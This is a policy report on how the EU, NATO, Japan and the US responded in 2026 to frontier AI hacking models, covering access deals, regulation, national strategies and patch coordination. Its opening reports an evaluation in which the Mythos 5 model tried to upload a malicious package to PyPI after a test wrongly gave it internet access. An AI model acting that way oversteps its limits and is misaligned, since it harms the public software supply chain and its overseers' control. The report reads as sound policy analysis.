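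The EU had some reason to be cautious. BDM reports that at about the time ENISA got the model, Anthropic published an evaluation in which Mythos 5 tried to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the main public collection of Python software, after a badly configured test let it reach the open internet. An agency that connected such a model to live EU systems without preparation would have taken a real risk.

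The Commission is now working with ENISA on a general scheme for access to advanced models. It includes a secure testing platform, built with the Commission's Joint Research Centre and due by the end of 2026. ENISA started testing Mythos 5 before that date, so a simpler arrangement was evidently good enough to begin with and might have been good enough in June.

### What ENISA received in September

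ENISA is allowed to use Mythos 5 only for defence. It did not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released on September 1. Techzine's source said that Britain's AISI did not have 5.1 either, so Anthropic was probably not singling out the EU. AISI later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

By September ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). In AISI's later tests, GPT-6 Astra took over the hardest simulated network in every run it completed, while Mythos 5 never completed AISI's hardest range. The model the EU had spent five months trying to get was therefore probably worse at hacking than GPT-6 Astra.

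Mythos 5 could still be useful, because one model may find a flaw that another misses, and having two suppliers protects ENISA if one withdraws. But ENISA had already got the best available hacking model from OpenAI, with much less publicity.

### What the AI Act can compel

In May, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, the EU would "ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos. But the AI Act could not have given ENISA the access it wanted, because the Act deals with a different kind of access.

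A regulator needs access to a model for a limited time, preferably with the safeguards off, to assess how dangerous it is. It can run the model on practice networks that contain nothing secret, and the assessment may give the regulator grounds for ordering the developer to reduce a risk. A defender uses the model to find flaws in its own software so that it can repair them. It needs access for as long as it has code to check, and it has to send the model real code.

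Under the AI Act, the Commission can compel developers to let it evaluate their models. Since August 2, Article 92 has let it request access to a general-purpose model to check whether the developer obeys the Act, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. The Commission can also require developers to reduce the risks of their most advanced models, and can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act does not require companies to supply cyber agencies, hospitals or power grids with a tool for finding flaws in their own systems.

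ENISA's tests probably don't fall under Article 55 of the Act, although BDM places them there. Article 55 lists duties of the companies that develop the riskiest models, such as evaluating them and reporting serious incidents. Anthropic also made its offer two months before the enforcement powers began, and in September Regnier credited a "constructive" collaboration rather than a legal demand. ENISA is a cybersecurity agency, not the regulator, and the restriction to defensive use suggests that it joined Glasswing. The word "testing" makes the two arrangements easy to confuse, since the Commission also hoped that access would give it a clearer picture of the risks.

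A power to compel evaluation can still help in bargaining for defensive access. A company that expects the AI Office to examine its models for years has reason to stay on good terms with the Commission, and ENISA's access came less than six weeks after the powers took effect. The timing fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because Anthropic was expanding Glasswing in August anyway and the obstacles to foreign access to Mythos 5 were gradually disappearing.

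In the spring there was also some doubt about whether the Act applied to Mythos. The Act covers models that a developer puts on the EU market, and Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. When Sioli discussed in May the commitments Anthropic had made by signing the EU's voluntary code of practice, she described what she hoped would happen if the model went on public sale. The release of Fable 5 weakened this doubt by putting the model underlying Mythos 5 on general sale.

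Another US order like the one in June would create a harder problem. The Commission could demand that Anthropic let European officials examine a model while the US Commerce Department forbade the company to show it to any foreigner. Anthropic could not obey both, and violating the US order could bring criminal penalties as well as fines. The only reason this conflict did not arise in 2026 is that the US controls ended a month before the EU's powers began. The Commission could also keep a model off the European market, but that would hurt European customers and would not help ENISA find flaws.

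### What national agencies did for themselves

Member states acted without waiting for the Commission. In the first weeks after the April announcement, Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a separate body from Britain's NCSC, reviewed what Anthropic had published but could not test the model. It concluded that defenders had the advantage for the moment, since large software makers were using Mythos Preview and there was no sign that attackers had anything comparable. It told organisations to expect more patches than usual, list the equipment they owned and look for products that their makers no longer updated.

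The Irish agency called Anthropic's decision to hold back the model "a responsible approach", although it is sometimes counted among the critics of restricted access. It wanted developers to widen access to trusted partners in industry and government around the world and to involve national incident response teams, which is roughly what Anthropic did in June.

In an April blog post, *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, CERT-EU warned that AI tools were finding and exploiting flaws too fast for the traditional cycle of patching, and described how it was changing its own services. In its July action plan, published by the Council of the EU, the Commission acknowledged that the most advanced AI hacking abilities come mainly from outside the EU. But it thought that existing models, including open ones, could already improve Europe's defences.

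By November OpenAI had given cyber models to national agencies in France (ANSSI), Germany and Poland, under arrangements that did not depend on ENISA's. Some companies were also making their own plans. The French bank BNP Paribas, for example, expanded its partnership with the French developer Mistral.

The Polish case is the best example of what an agency can do with such a model. CERT Polska, the national response team, used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in RouterOS, the operating system on network equipment from the Latvian company MikroTik. Its researchers directed the work and tested each finding on real devices. *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) reports that MikroTik released patches and that CERT Polska confirmed they stopped the attacks it had seen. Anyone who uses the equipment can install the patches, including agencies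 and companies in countries without access to restricted models.

ENISA used OpenAI's models to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use, and fixes are available for all four. In a larger project, ENISA and CERT-EU checked 27 pieces of software with several frontier models. The software's maintainers assessed 88 possible flaws and confirmed 95% of them (about 84). That rate is much higher than for curl, where Mythos Preview had raised four false alarms for one real vulnerability.

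However, the 95% covers only the reports that maintainers assessed, which may not be all of them, and a confirmed flaw isn't necessarily serious. The figure also combines results from all the models in the project. EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) points out that OpenAI gave no separate rate for its own models. It is unclear whether Mythos 5 was among the others. The reviewers examined only source code, so the project did not test whether an attacker could have exploited the flaws in a running application.

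### NATO's arrangement with OpenAI

OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, published on November 17, made most of these European results widely known and announced the company's work with NATO. OpenAI gives the alliance's "core institutions" access to its cybersecurity models through the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which runs NATO's own networks. The access is part of Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders.

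Press accounts of the announcement do not say which model NATO can use. Tucker (2026), in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI*, describes it as the most advanced, which could mean GPT-6 Cyber, for which OpenAI requires a separate approval, or GPT-6.2 Astra with its standard safeguards. Those safeguards block much of the help with exploits that a team testing NATO's defences would want.

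OpenAI said NATO uses up to 300 billion tokens a month on its models. AISI allows a model 100 million tokens for one attempt to take over a simulated company network, so NATO's peak monthly use would be enough for 3,000 such attempts. This is heavy use, but the figure is a maximum, OpenAI did not say which months it covers, and it probably includes text that a model processes again at every step of a long task. Token counts also don't measure results. OpenAI reported flaws found and fixed by ENISA and CERT Polska, but gave no such number for NATO.

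NCIA's general manager, Dylan Browne, said the agency would use what it learned about token consumption to control costs and compare competing products. NATO apparently still regards OpenAI as one of several possible suppliers. It may already have another supplier, since Techzine lists it as a member of Project Glasswing. Techzine does not say when NATO joined or what it does with Mythos.

OpenAI also supported Crossed Swords, an exercise that NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, the CCDCOE, held from November 2 to 6, according to Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026). The exercise trains commanders to manage cyber operations and specialists to carry them out alongside conventional forces. About 240 people from 40 countries, including some outside NATO's 32 members, took part the previous year, according to Dall and Hladky's *Exercise Crossed Swords*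 (2025). In a new part of the training in 2026, participants used Daybreak to build AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps with little help. They then used the agents in cyber operations and judged how well they performed. The instructors emphasised keeping humans in charge.

Crossed Swords covers attack as well as defence. *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the use of Daybreak as part of offensive training, an awkward fit for a programme that OpenAI presents as help for defenders. Daybreak's rules allow authorised attacks on a practice network, much as they allow penetration testing, and defenders need to know how attackers work. But an officer who has learned to direct an attacking agent in Tallinn can use the same skill in a real operation with another model, where OpenAI's terms would not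 apply.

NATO's access covers the alliance's institutions, not the ministries, hospitals and power companies of each member. A member without its own agreement still gets better-protected shared networks, and its specialists can gain experience with the models at NATO or at an exercise. If NATO reports a flaw in commercial software to the maker, the member also gets the patch. But it cannot use NATO's account to search its own tax system for flaws. For that it has to apply to OpenAI itself, as France, Germany and Poland did in some form. Ukraine, which belongs to neither NATO nor the EU, also applied, and its digital ministry uses Daybreak to defend civilian infrastructure.

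Access granted to an alliance is also unusually exposed to American export rules, because the June order against Anthropic distinguished between people by nationality and NATO's teams mix nationalities. Under a similar order against OpenAI, an American analyst at NCIA could in principle keep using the model while a German colleague could not. OpenAI would more likely do what Anthropic did in June and switch the model off for both.

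## How national cybersecurity strategies were revised

Access to a hacking model helps a country only if its ministries, hospitals and power companies can act on what the model finds. Governments therefore revised their instructions on cyber defence while they negotiated for access. Between May and November 2026, Japan adopted an emergency package, rewrote its national AI plan, approved new standards for critical infrastructure and announced a second emergency package worth $63 million. It kept its formal cybersecurity strategy from 2025.

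### What each kind of document can do

The documents that news reports call strategies differ in authority and funding. A formal national strategy sets a government's priorities for several years, and ministries are expected to follow it. The money comes through the ordinary budget, and companies usually take on new duties only when a law or a regulator's rules impose them. An agency's strategy, such as the one the FBI published in September 2026, directs only that agency's work.

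An emergency package is a list of actions that ministries agree to take soon, mostly with the powers and staff they already have. Some packages include new money. Guidance tells organisations what the government would like them to do. A water company can ignore it without breaking any rule, although its regulator may later ask why.

Mythos Preview appeared only months after Japan finished its first AI plan. An emergency package was the quickest way to respond because ministries could adopt one without a new law.

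### Project YATA-Shield

The financial sector acted first here too. Banks, IT service providers, the government and the Bank of Japan agreed in April to work on the threat together, and their specialists met on May 14, according to the Financial Services Agency's *Working Group under the “Public-Private Coordination Meeting on Strengthening Cybersecurity Measures”* (2026). Jiji Press' *Japan’s Takaichi Urges Govt to Take Cybersecurity Measures* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told cabinet members on May 12 to act as soon as possible. On May 18, 41 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the ministries held their first joint meeting on the subject and adopted Project YATA-Shield.

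The "YATA" in Project YATA-Shield stands for "Yielding Advanced Threat Awareness with AI". It also refers to the Yata no Kagami, a sacred mirror, because the government wanted an accurate picture of the threat. The package has nine measures. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起*, a briefing based on the official summary, divides them into two groups.

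Five measures concern finding and repairing vulnerabilities:

1. The government will work more closely with foreign governments and large technology companies.
2. It will warn software makers to look for flaws in their products.
3. Japan's AI safety institute will provide technical support.
4. The government will promote new technology, which the later AI plan describes as AI tools for finding and correcting flaws.
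5. It will use capable models to strengthen its own ability to deal with cyberattacks.

The other four concern the organisations that attackers might target:

1. The government will send an alert to operators of critical infrastructure.
2. Finance will take the first practical steps, and other sectors will follow.
3. The government will support training.
4. Government agencies will improve the protection of their own systems.

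Foreign cooperation mattered most at the start, because on May 18 Japan was preparing for a model its government could not yet use. Masaaki Taira, the ruling party's lead on cybersecurity, said in Jiji Press' *Japan’s Mythos Response “Must Involve Big Tech”* (2026), "We must involve Big Tech".

The package warns software makers to use capable AI to reduce the number of flaws in a product before releasing it. After release, they should track newly found flaws, write patches early and get them to customers quickly. This rightly assigns some of the work to software makers, since a railway can install a patch for its ticketing software but usually cannot write one.

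In the package, the government could give its own agencies much firmer orders than it could give companies. It told agency heads to take charge, follow the government's existing common security standards and review how they install patches. Each agency and the National Cybersecurity Office, which coordinates the government's cyber defence, would audit progress. The official summary gives no budget or deadlines for any of the nine measures.

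### What operators were asked to do

Nine government bodies, including the police and the defence ministry, issued the alert to infrastructure operators on the day they adopted the package. It went to operators in 15 sectors, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Strengthen Cyber Defense for Critical Infrastructure*, and also covered local governments and defence companies. The full text of the alert, the National Cybersecurity Office's *AI 性能の高度化を踏まえたサイバーセキュリティ対策の強化について* (2026), names Mythos Preview as the main reason for acting. It only makes requests and does not threaten penalties.

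The first request is for senior managers to treat security as a necessary investment, assign money and staff to it, and check the results themselves. The second is for basic measures such as keeping backups, controlling who can log in, and planning how to keep working after an attack.

Much of this second part comes from abroad. The ministries cite the British AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview to support regular updates, strong access controls and thorough logging. They take from CISA the idea that an operator should be able to cut its outside connections, keep its service running in isolation and restore damaged systems before reconnecting. For a power company, this means practising how to run the grid without the internet.

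The third request responds more directly to the new models. The ministries say operators should expect software makers to find and fix flaws faster, and attackers to exploit them sooner. They ask operators to reconsider known flaws they have left unrepaired and to decide in advance how to choose among many urgent patches. Because a patch can interrupt a service, they also recommend settling beforehand who makes that decision.

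The ministries also encourage operators to use capable AI to defend themselves, for example by detecting intruders or finding flaws. In a footnote, they warn operators to manage the risk that confidential information leaks or that a supplier uses it for training. This warning would apply to an operator that sends its code to an American model.

The Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism briefed its sectors ten days later. Its *ＡＩ性能の高度化を踏まえたサイバーセキュリティ対策の強化について* (2026) breaks the basics down into nine areas, with practical examples such as listing all equipment, testing whether backups work and checking the security of contractors. It also warns that a network with no internet connection is not necessarily safe, which is useful advice for railways and ports because their control systems often rely on that separation.

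The alert's requests can still have some force, because it says ministries will check how operators are carrying out the basic measures, and a bank or railway has reason to cooperate with the ministry that supervises it. But the alert sets no common deadline and describes no consequence for an operator that does little.

On June 12 the Japanese government revised the security guidelines for its own organisations and asked them to consider suspending a system when someone finds a vulnerability, so that staff can patch it quickly, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Updates Cybersecurity Guidelines* (2026). Agencies also had to draw up plans for dealing with possible flaws. Deliberately taking a public service offline disrupts the people who use it, and an agency that has never planned for this may delay the patch to avoid the decision.

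### The revised AI plan

A 2025 law on AI requires Japan's government to have an AI Basic Plan, which gives the plan a firmer legal basis than YATA-Shield. The Cabinet adopted the first plan on December 23, 2025. Less than six months later, on June 19, 2026, the government published a draft revision for public comment. Computer Weekly's *Japan revises AI strategy amid frontier AI threats* (2026) linked the quick revision to the arrival of models such as Mythos.

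The English text of the draft *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) from Japan's Cabinet Office refers to "high-performance AI" in its cybersecurity passages and does not name Mythos there. The May alert used the same term for models with strong cybersecurity abilities. The connection to Mythos is still clear, because the draft adopts the measures in the YATA-Shield package, and the alert issued under that package named the model.

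The most important addition concerns testing. The draft gives Japan's AI safety institute the job of collecting information on models' cybersecurity performance and evaluating it. In the official summary in May, the government had promised only technical support from the institute. It now also promises to hire more technical specialists, prepare places to run the tests and make sure ministries use the results when they revise their guidelines.

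Using the results could matter as much as running the tests. For example, if Japan's institute found that a new model could defeat a common type of login, the financial regulator could change its advice to banks before attackers had a similar model. But the plan does not give the institute a right to obtain models, so it will either rely on developers' cooperation, as Britain's AISI does, or test models already on sale.

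Japan's Cabinet adopted the final text of the Cabinet Office's *Japan’s Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) on July 14. It replaces the draft's "high-performance AI" with "highly capable frontier AI" and gives more prominence to using such models to check critical government systems for vulnerabilities. Both English versions are provisional translations, so small differences in wording may mean little.

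The addition of models to the list of parts of the AI industry in which Japan wanted more autonomy for government, defence and critical infrastructure looks more substantial. The draft's list included computing power, data platforms and applications. The government published the draft a week after the American export control order, so officials may have had the order in mind when they finished the text, although the plan does not mention it.

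Japan wants to inspect critical government systems with the most capable models and to avoid "excessive dependence" on any one country or company. These aims are hard to combine for now because the most capable models are mostly American. Having OpenAI as a second supplier only partly solves this, because it is subject to the same American export law as Anthropic.

Twelve ministries and agencies share responsibility for the main cybersecurity item in Japan's AI plan, and the Cabinet Secretariat coordinates them. The item has no budget or completion date. However, the government promises to revise the plan every year for the foreseeable future and to measure progress with indicators, according to the Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Japan’s Second AI Basic Plan* (2026). The annual revisions give outsiders a regular chance to ask about progress.

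### The formal strategy and the July decisions

In the summer of 2026, Japan's government was still citing its 2025 Cybersecurity Strategy, for example in the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' white paper, *令和8年版 情報通信白書* (2026). The government put its response to frontier AI in lower-level documents instead. On July 31, a headquarters led by the prime minister approved four of them, which 清水 and 石川 (2026), two lawyers at Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, describe in *サイバーセキュリティ戦略本部、「重要インフラのサイバーセキュリティ対策のための統一基準」等を決定*.

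The annual plan, *Cybersecurity 2026*, makes YATA-Shield one of two special priorities for the year. The other is cybersecurity's role in economic growth, which covers training, support for smaller organisations and security ratings for suppliers. The government thus made YATA-Shield, an emergency package from May, part of its regular work without writing a new strategy.

The new standards for critical infrastructure may have more lasting effects. Protection previously varied in quality between sectors because they had no common standard. The government had also never named all the operators it expected to follow its plan, and the plan did not cover some companies that economic security law treats as essential. The new standards cover 16 sectors, and the responsible ministries will name the operators in plans that they update about once a year.

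The standards mainly bind ministries. They affect operators through the detailed security rules that ministries and industry associations then write for each sector. These rules must cover money and staff for security, control of suppliers, monitoring, backups, recovery and new threats, including AI that makes attacks faster and larger. The lawyers expected the standards to take effect in October 2026, after a public consultation.

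Mythos prompted only part of this. The government was already asking for comments on a draft of the standards in April, so most of the work probably began before Anthropic announced the model. Frontier AI gave officials a reason to hurry and added an item to the list, but the plan to name operators addressed older problems.

The last two documents are smaller. One adjusts an existing action plan for infrastructure to fit the standards. The other promotes threat hunting, which means searching a network for intruders that the usual security tools have missed. The government will offer training and share its analysis of attack methods with agencies, infrastructure operators and other companies whose secrets could do serious damage if stolen. This is a sensible response to models that move quickly through a network once inside, but small organizations such as local hospitals may not have staff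 free to attend the training.

### A second package, with money

The measures taken in the spring and summer did not prevent a wave of cyberattacks in Japan that autumn. *A spate of cyber attacks has rocked Japan* (Martins, 2026) reported that by late October more than 100 cyberattacks had hit major sectors in the country that year, and the ruling party was calling for an emergency task force on AI defences. SecurityWeek's *Japan Announces Emergency Cybersecurity Package Following a Wave of Attacks* (2026) reported that dozens of companies and government agencies had suffered break-ins and leaks of customers' data.

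These totals do not show how many attackers used AI, or whether a frontier model found any of the flaws they exploited. They are also weak evidence of whether YATA-Shield worked, because five months is a short time to replace old equipment or train staff, and nobody can count the attacks that better patching prevented.

Japan's government announced its second package on November 6. It is worth $63 million and includes better threat intelligence, faster incident response and a team that will use AI to test systems for vulnerabilities, according to Ofonagoro (2026) in *Japan Unveils Cybersecurity Package to Combat AI-Assisted Attacks*. News On Japan's *Japan to Establish Cyber Rescue Team to Combat Rising Cyberattacks* reported the day before that experts from government and private companies will also form a rescue team that can go to organisations under serious attack.

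This package offers organisations practical help, whereas the May alert mostly offered advice. The sum is modest for a country with 16 critical sectors, and less than the $100 million in credits that Anthropic offered the first Glasswing members.

Japan also planned to ask American AI companies for early information about software vulnerabilities, according to iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data*. South Korea's science ministry had asked Anthropic for similar information in May. Japan was still seeking it in November, five months after it got Mythos Preview, which suggests that access to a model does not include access to what other users find with it. A government can search only some software itself, so a warning that a widely used product has a serious flaw may be more useful than another licence.

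### How other governments compare

On May 29, eleven days after Japan's package, South Korea's science ministry presented a draft plan to protect private companies against AI-based attacks, because officials feared that AI would find vulnerabilities faster than existing defences could handle them, Digital Today reported. The draft set up a joint response by government and business. The ministry was still seeking access to Mythos at the time, so it could not assume that Korean defenders would have the model.

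The European Union has more law to build on but less direct control. The European Commission's July action plan does not itself impose duties on power companies. Such duties come mainly from NIS2, so the plan's advice has less legal backing in member states that have not yet put NIS2 into national law.

The US president can give agencies binding instructions with deadlines, as he did in the June 2 order. But he cannot give them new funding this way, and CISA was already short of staff. A Japanese ministry without a budget line faces much the same problem.

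Britain affected other countries' plans mainly through its tests. Japan's ministries, for example, relied on AISI's findings when they had no access to Mythos Preview. On June 22, Britain and the other Five Eyes countries issued a joint statement to leaders on frontier AI. Such a statement can get a chief executive's attention, but it has no legal force and provides no money for repairs.

The table sets out what the main Japanese documents require, with the Korean draft and the American order for comparison.

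| Date in 2026 | Document | Main duties or requests | Money and deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 18 | Japan, Project YATA-Shield | Agencies must review patching; operators and software makers receive requests | None in the official summary |
| May 29 | South Korea, draft plan for private-sector security | Government and companies respond jointly to AI-based threats | Still a draft on that date |
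| June 2 | United States, executive order | CISA must help agencies, local authorities and critical operators get defensive tools | 30 days for CISA's directives |
| June 12 | Japan, revised guidelines for government bodies | Plan for vulnerabilities and study suspending systems to patch them | None reported by Jiji Press |
| July 14 | Japan, second AI Basic Plan | Japan's AI safety institute evaluates models' cybersecurity performance; agencies inspect critical systems with frontier AI | No sum for these items; yearly revision of the plan |
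| July 31 | Japan, infrastructure standards | Ministries name operators and set security rules in 16 sectors | Expected to take effect in October |
| November 6 | Japan, second emergency package | AI testing team and rescue team | $63 million |

### Is this old advice with more urgency?

Established security practices still largely apply. *今話題の Claude Mythos 騒動をまとめる* (坂本, 2026), by a data scientist at the Japanese think tank Daiwa Institute of Research, concluded in May that companies needed a new mindset and more speed, but that the essential measures were the same as before. Takanori Nishiyama of the security company Keeper Security told Computer Weekly that the principles of good security had not changed much, but that applying them consistently had become more important. Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, believes that AI exposes old weaknesses.

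The documents support them. The transport ministry's nine areas would all have been familiar to a security manager before Mythos, and the training that the May alert recommended came from existing programmes.

Repeating old advice can still be right. The attacker who used commercial AI services in February, for example, got in through weak passwords. If many of a country's organisations still lack backups or a list of their equipment, fixing that helps more than a sophisticated new plan.

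Basic security measures may no longer be enough. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of AISI's Zero Energy network in every attempt, despite the network's standard defences. Nobody was monitoring the network, so the test does not show that good defences are useless. But it suggests that an operator who completes a checklist and then monitors nothing could lose control of a network within hours. Threat hunting and practice in running a service offline address this danger better than more reminders to install patches.

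Several parts of Japan's response are substantively new. The government now plans to inspect its own critical systems with frontier models, and wants its AI safety institute to measure how well such models hack. It has asked agencies to consider shutting down working services over flaws that nobody has yet exploited. It also tells operators to prepare for many serious flaws at once, so they need a way of deciding which to fix first as well as a commitment to patch quickly.

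Most of these new tasks fall on the government. Private operators received mainly familiar advice, a warning that they have less time to follow it, and, since November, the prospect of outside help in a serious attack. That is probably enough for large banks. A small water utility with one IT employee lacks the staff to do the work, and a national rescue team can help only a few operators at once.

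## How governments speed up the repair of software flaws

A utility with one IT employee cannot install a patch until someone has found the flaw, confirmed it and written the fix. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws in open-source software, and its maintainers, many of them volunteers, had released patches for 629. Governments have tried to speed up several parts of this work. The United States opened Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for vulnerability reports, and gave its civilian agencies as little as three days to fix their most dangerous flaws. Finance ministers and supervisors warned banks to prepare.

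### One flaw on its way to a patch

Ghost is a program for publishing websites and newsletters. A Claude model found a flaw in it that let anyone read a site's database without logging in. Anthropic (2026) lists the flaw as critical on its public dashboard of such findings. Fixing a flaw like this requires validating it, reporting it privately, writing and releasing a patch, and then installing the patch on every affected machine.

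AI has shortened the discovery of flaws the most. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

Validation is much slower. Anthropic has hired six outside security firms to reproduce each suspected flaw, judge its severity and write a report for the maintainer. By November they had reviewed 6,376 findings, about 17% of the total, and confirmed 94.2% of those. Anthropic calls this human review "the rate limiting step" and has not yet reported some confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity.

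The report goes to the maintainer in private, so that attackers do not learn of the flaw before a patch exists. From January 2027, Anthropic plans to shorten the wait before publication from the usual 90 days to 30 for serious flaws, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A shorter wait presses slow maintainers to act, but it could expose a project's users if its only maintainer is away.

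A model can draft a patch in minutes, but the maintainer still has to decide whether the flaw matters, check that the repair breaks nothing else and release a new version. Then everyone who runs the software has to install it. Anthropic counts patches when they are released, so its total of 629 does not measure how many machines are safe. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, counts 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. Attackers have exploited two of them, including the Ghost flaw.

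### More reports than maintainers can read

In October Anthropic began letting open-source projects join its OSS Scanner service, which sends them reports straight from the model, without the human review that limits how quickly Anthropic can send them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service only for projects that can already keep up with serious reports, and acknowledges that many projects are overwhelmed.

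The service moves validation from Anthropic to the maintainers. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a data transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Glasswing* that since October 26 curl has required reports of low- and medium-severity flaws to be filed publicly. The maintainers no longer have to handle these reports confidentially, but attackers can now read them too.

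Some of the extra work was avoidable. Anthropic's count of unreviewed reports sent to maintainers fell from nearly 5,000 in October to 3,225 by November 2. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that many reports duplicated the company's other findings and that the company had withdrawn some others. Maintainers may already have spent time on these reports.

The model also overstates severity. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, calculated that among flaws with ratings from both Claude and the maintainers in September, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Maintainers therefore have to read every report marked urgent to find the ones that are.

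Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search that checks every finding and attaches a proof before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The projects and flaws may have been easier to deal with, but the result suggests that maintainers fix more flaws when someone else has already checked them.

Large companies have coped better. In a May update, Anthropic said that one release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Both companies have paid engineers and control their own code.

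### Gold Eagle

The June 2 order directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director. The White House launched it on July 14 as Gold Eagle. According to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, it is based in the Treasury and supported by the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA.

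AI developers, open-source groups and infrastructure companies can voluntarily report flaws to Gold Eagle. It checks the reports, removes duplicates and sends the rest to the software's makers through VINCE, a platform at Carnegie Mellon University that CISA already used for this purpose, according to *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Gold Eagle is also meant to tell defenders which flaws to fix first and to stop several companies from scanning the same code.

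Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to fix anything. When it launched, the administration had not decided who would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Two weeks later, K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) still found no guidance on taking part or on confidentiality. These gaps are serious because foreign intelligence services would want to steal a list of unfixed flaws in American infrastructure.

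Companies have other reasons to hesitate. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by reporting a flaw. A foreign software maker might also wonder whether the NSA would see a flaw in its product before the patch was ready.

The White House (2026) announcement describes only work on vulnerabilities. CNBC reported that Gold Eagle would also decide who gets new models, but that report is disputed. If it was right, companies would have a strong incentive to take part, but their participation would hardly be voluntary.

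*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts doubted the Carnegie Mellon team behind VINCE had enough analysts. The experts thought the government's promises were overblown but saw some value in help with setting priorities. Luta Security, a consultancy that helps organisations handle vulnerability reports, points out that Gold Eagle can coordinate only its own participants. Researchers elsewhere will keep scanning the same programs and sending their own reports.

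According to the launch announcement, Gold Eagle had already begun taking in vulnerabilities, but the announcement included no figures. A fair test would measure how many reports it has checked, how many duplicates it has removed and how quickly software makers have released patches. Without those figures, there is little reason to credit it with speeding up repairs.

### CISA's deadlines

Unlike Gold Eagle, CISA can give binding orders, though only to civilian federal agencies. These orders concern the last step, installation. On June 10, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which replaced two older directives. CISA (2026) explained that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the exploitation of the flaw it fixes.

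Under the previous directive, agencies generally had two weeks to fix any recent flaw in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. Now the deadline depends on four questions:

1. Can someone reach the affected system from the internet?
2. Is the flaw in the catalogue?
3. Can an attacker automate every step of the exploit?
4. Does the exploit give total control of the system, or only partial control?

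If all four answers are the worst ones, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must also check whether an intruder has already got in. Other combinations allow 14 or 60 days. A flaw that meets none of the four criteria can wait until the system's next major upgrade. In a trial at one large agency, about 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and over 60% could wait, according to *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide from Tenable, which sells tools for this work.

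Even a three-day deadline is demanding. CISA's accompanying guidance recommends that agencies start assessing the most dangerous flaws within two hours of their appearance in the catalogue, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. Staff should save evidence of a break-in before they patch, since restarting a machine can erase it. For comparison, Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, cited by Tenable, found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities in the catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median repair took 43 days.

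Postponing the less dangerous flaws is sensible when staff are short, but AI makes it riskier. Anthropic's researchers worried in April that Mythos Preview could combine several flaws in one attack. A flaw that gives an attacker little on its own may therefore be more useful as part of a chain, but the four questions cover each flaw separately. The catalogue has a similar weakness, because CISA adds a flaw only after somebody has exploited it.

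FedRAMP (2026), which certifies cloud services for federal use, is stricter in telling providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence that they cannot. That is a better assumption now that AI models write exploits.

FedRAMP also has a clearer penalty, as cloud providers that do not follow its new rules will lose their certification after March 7, 2027. CISA did not penalise agencies that missed deadlines under the earlier directive, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. The new deadlines take effect on December 7, 2026, so it is too early to know whether agencies can meet them.

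### Duties on software makers

Neither Gold Eagle nor CISA's directive obliges a private software maker to write a patch. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to repair flaws without delay, a duty due to start in December 2027. From September 11, 2026, they must also report any flaw in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning to a national response team and ENISA within 24 hours of learning of it.

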